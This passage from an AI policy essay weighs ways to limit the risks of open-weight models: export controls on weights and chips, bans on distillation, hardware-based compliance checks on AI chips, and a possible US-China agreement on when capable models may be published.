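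The reason for a restriction matters too. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that the State Department has also objected that Chinese models advance Beijing's narratives. A ban on that ground would look much more like censorship of a viewpoint than a rule against models that can build working attacks on a power grid, which is about what a model does. A government can also choose what it buys without forbidding anyone else to publish it. The same article cites two analysts, Kyle Chan and Daniel Remler, who think procurement rules and published security findings would be more workable than an outright ban.

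### Export controls and chips

Export law works well for private transfers of model weights but poorly for open release and APIs, the two main ways people get access to models. American export rules generally don't apply to material that anyone can freely obtain, such as open weights. When foreigners use a closed model through an API, its weights may never leave the country, and Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that what has been exported in that case is unsettled.

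Extending export controls to open publication would require developers to check every recipient. Just Security objects that this would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, where developers have to pass through.

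Chips are the clearest example because few companies can make the best ones. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, adds memory and the networks that connect chips (FDD, 2025). It argues that well-chosen controls raise China's costs and delay its models. Some chips still get past the controls. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which the Commerce Department tried to prevent with a new rule in November 2026.

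Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to a deeper limit, which is that developers can improve their methods when they can't get more chips. If controls halve a developer's computing power, the sixfold estimate implies that roughly four and a half months of efficiency gains would make up for it. The developer would still be behind where it would have been without the controls, and it needs chips to test new methods, so chip controls can plausibly add months to the capability lag.

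### Distillation

Limits on distillation target the other way open developers catch up. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of running a platform to distill American models on a large scale. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the treasury secretary said sanctions were possible. In August, senators introduced a bill against foreign adversaries who extract key technical features of closed American models, and the bill went to the Senate banking committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5252 (119th) Legislative Design*, 2026).

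The government can punish a company it catches, but catching one is difficult because a developer collecting training data sends questions and receives answers just as any large customer does. The House report describes networks of fake accounts and intermediaries that hide who is asking. Closed developers could verify every heavy user's identity and look for accounts that behave alike, though this would reduce privacy and place some burden on honest customers.

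Even a perfectly enforced ban on distillation might not change much. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which would gain from such a ban, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, also thinks people overstate its effect. Suppose open developers lag by six months and would lag by seven without distillation. Stopping it entirely would then give defenders one extra month. That month is worth having if identity checks are cheap, but sanctions imposed after the weights are public would come too late to gain it.

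### Checks built into chips

Gomes would build safeguards into the hardware that models run on. One design, called FlexHEG, seals an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. It could prove that a training run used fewer than a set number of operations, without revealing anything else about the model. Several governments could jointly hold the power to change the rules.

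Gomes proposes three rules to begin with:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
2. The most capable models run only on approved hardware, in a form that nobody can duplicate.
3. Chips report their compliance periodically and lose some of their abilities if they miss a deadline. A chip without an internet connection could use a renewable licence.

The record would help enforce a compute threshold and could cover developers in any country that bought the chips. But better evidence wouldn't fix a threshold that misclassifies models. The record would also miss the ten-example fine-tuning that strips a model's safeguards, which Gomes describes as the central weakness of other rules. The second rule is hard to combine with open weights, because people can't freely download and change a model that runs only in approved, uncopyable instances. It is much better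 suited to protecting closed models from theft.

The technology isn't ready for frontier models either. Existing secure processors mostly protect ordinary computer chips, and in one set of tests that Gomes cites, graphics chips ran language models about 12 times faster on average. Manufacturers would have to build the full system into new chips, and the old ones would keep working for years.

Even if the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had hardware checks, there would be as many unchecked chips after three years as at the start. They would make up only an eighth of the stock, but better training methods would let their owners do far more with them. Hardware checks are therefore worth developing as a way to verify an agreement among large developers, but they can't yet replace a decision about whether to publish a model.

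### What an agreement with China would add

National rules differ enough that a developer can choose where to publish a model. Özcan and colleagues compared the EU, the United States, China and the UK and found no common standard for when an advanced model should be released openly. A restriction in one country stops being effective once somebody publishes an equally capable model in another.

Suppose an American developer holds back a dangerous model that a Chinese developer could match and publish in five months, and that developers everywhere else would need 14 months to match and publish. An American rule alone would delay open access by five months. If China applied the same rule, the delay would be 14 months, giving defenders nine more months.

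The two countries have enough of the world's hardware for such an agreement to matter. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in AI clusters and China about 15%, according to data Gomes cites. But Anthropic's disclosure makes a lasting pause look harder. backslashN took it to mean that developers outside the monitored data centres could soon have enough computing power to be dangerous, which would weaken treaties that rely on watching large clusters.

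Breaches of a publication rule would at least be easy to see. Inspectors would need access to data centres to know what a country was training, but anyone can tell when a company posts weights under its own name. An anonymous leak would be harder to attribute. The agreement couldn't undo either kind of release, so it would have to rely mainly on measures taken beforehand: common tests, a shared list of dangerous abilities, and notice to the other government before a developer publishes a model that has one of them.

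MacCarthy thinks the American and Chinese governments could cooperate on narrow technical risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, while they continue to compete over chips. They already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres. He would require every model to pass the same safety tests to enter the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. Uren expects Beijing to have its own reasons to take part, since a government that values control is unlikely to stay comfortable with companies giving powerful hacking tools to everyone.

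Gomes wants a wider institution, with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, and regional bodies under organisations such as the African Union to do the checks. This would take longer to set up, but it addresses an objection that a deal between the United States and China would invite. Countries that can't train frontier models would bear much of the burden of a restriction, because they would have to rent models they could no longer download. They would have more reason to help enforce the agreement if it guaranteed them notice, a right of appeal and continued access to models that pass the tests.
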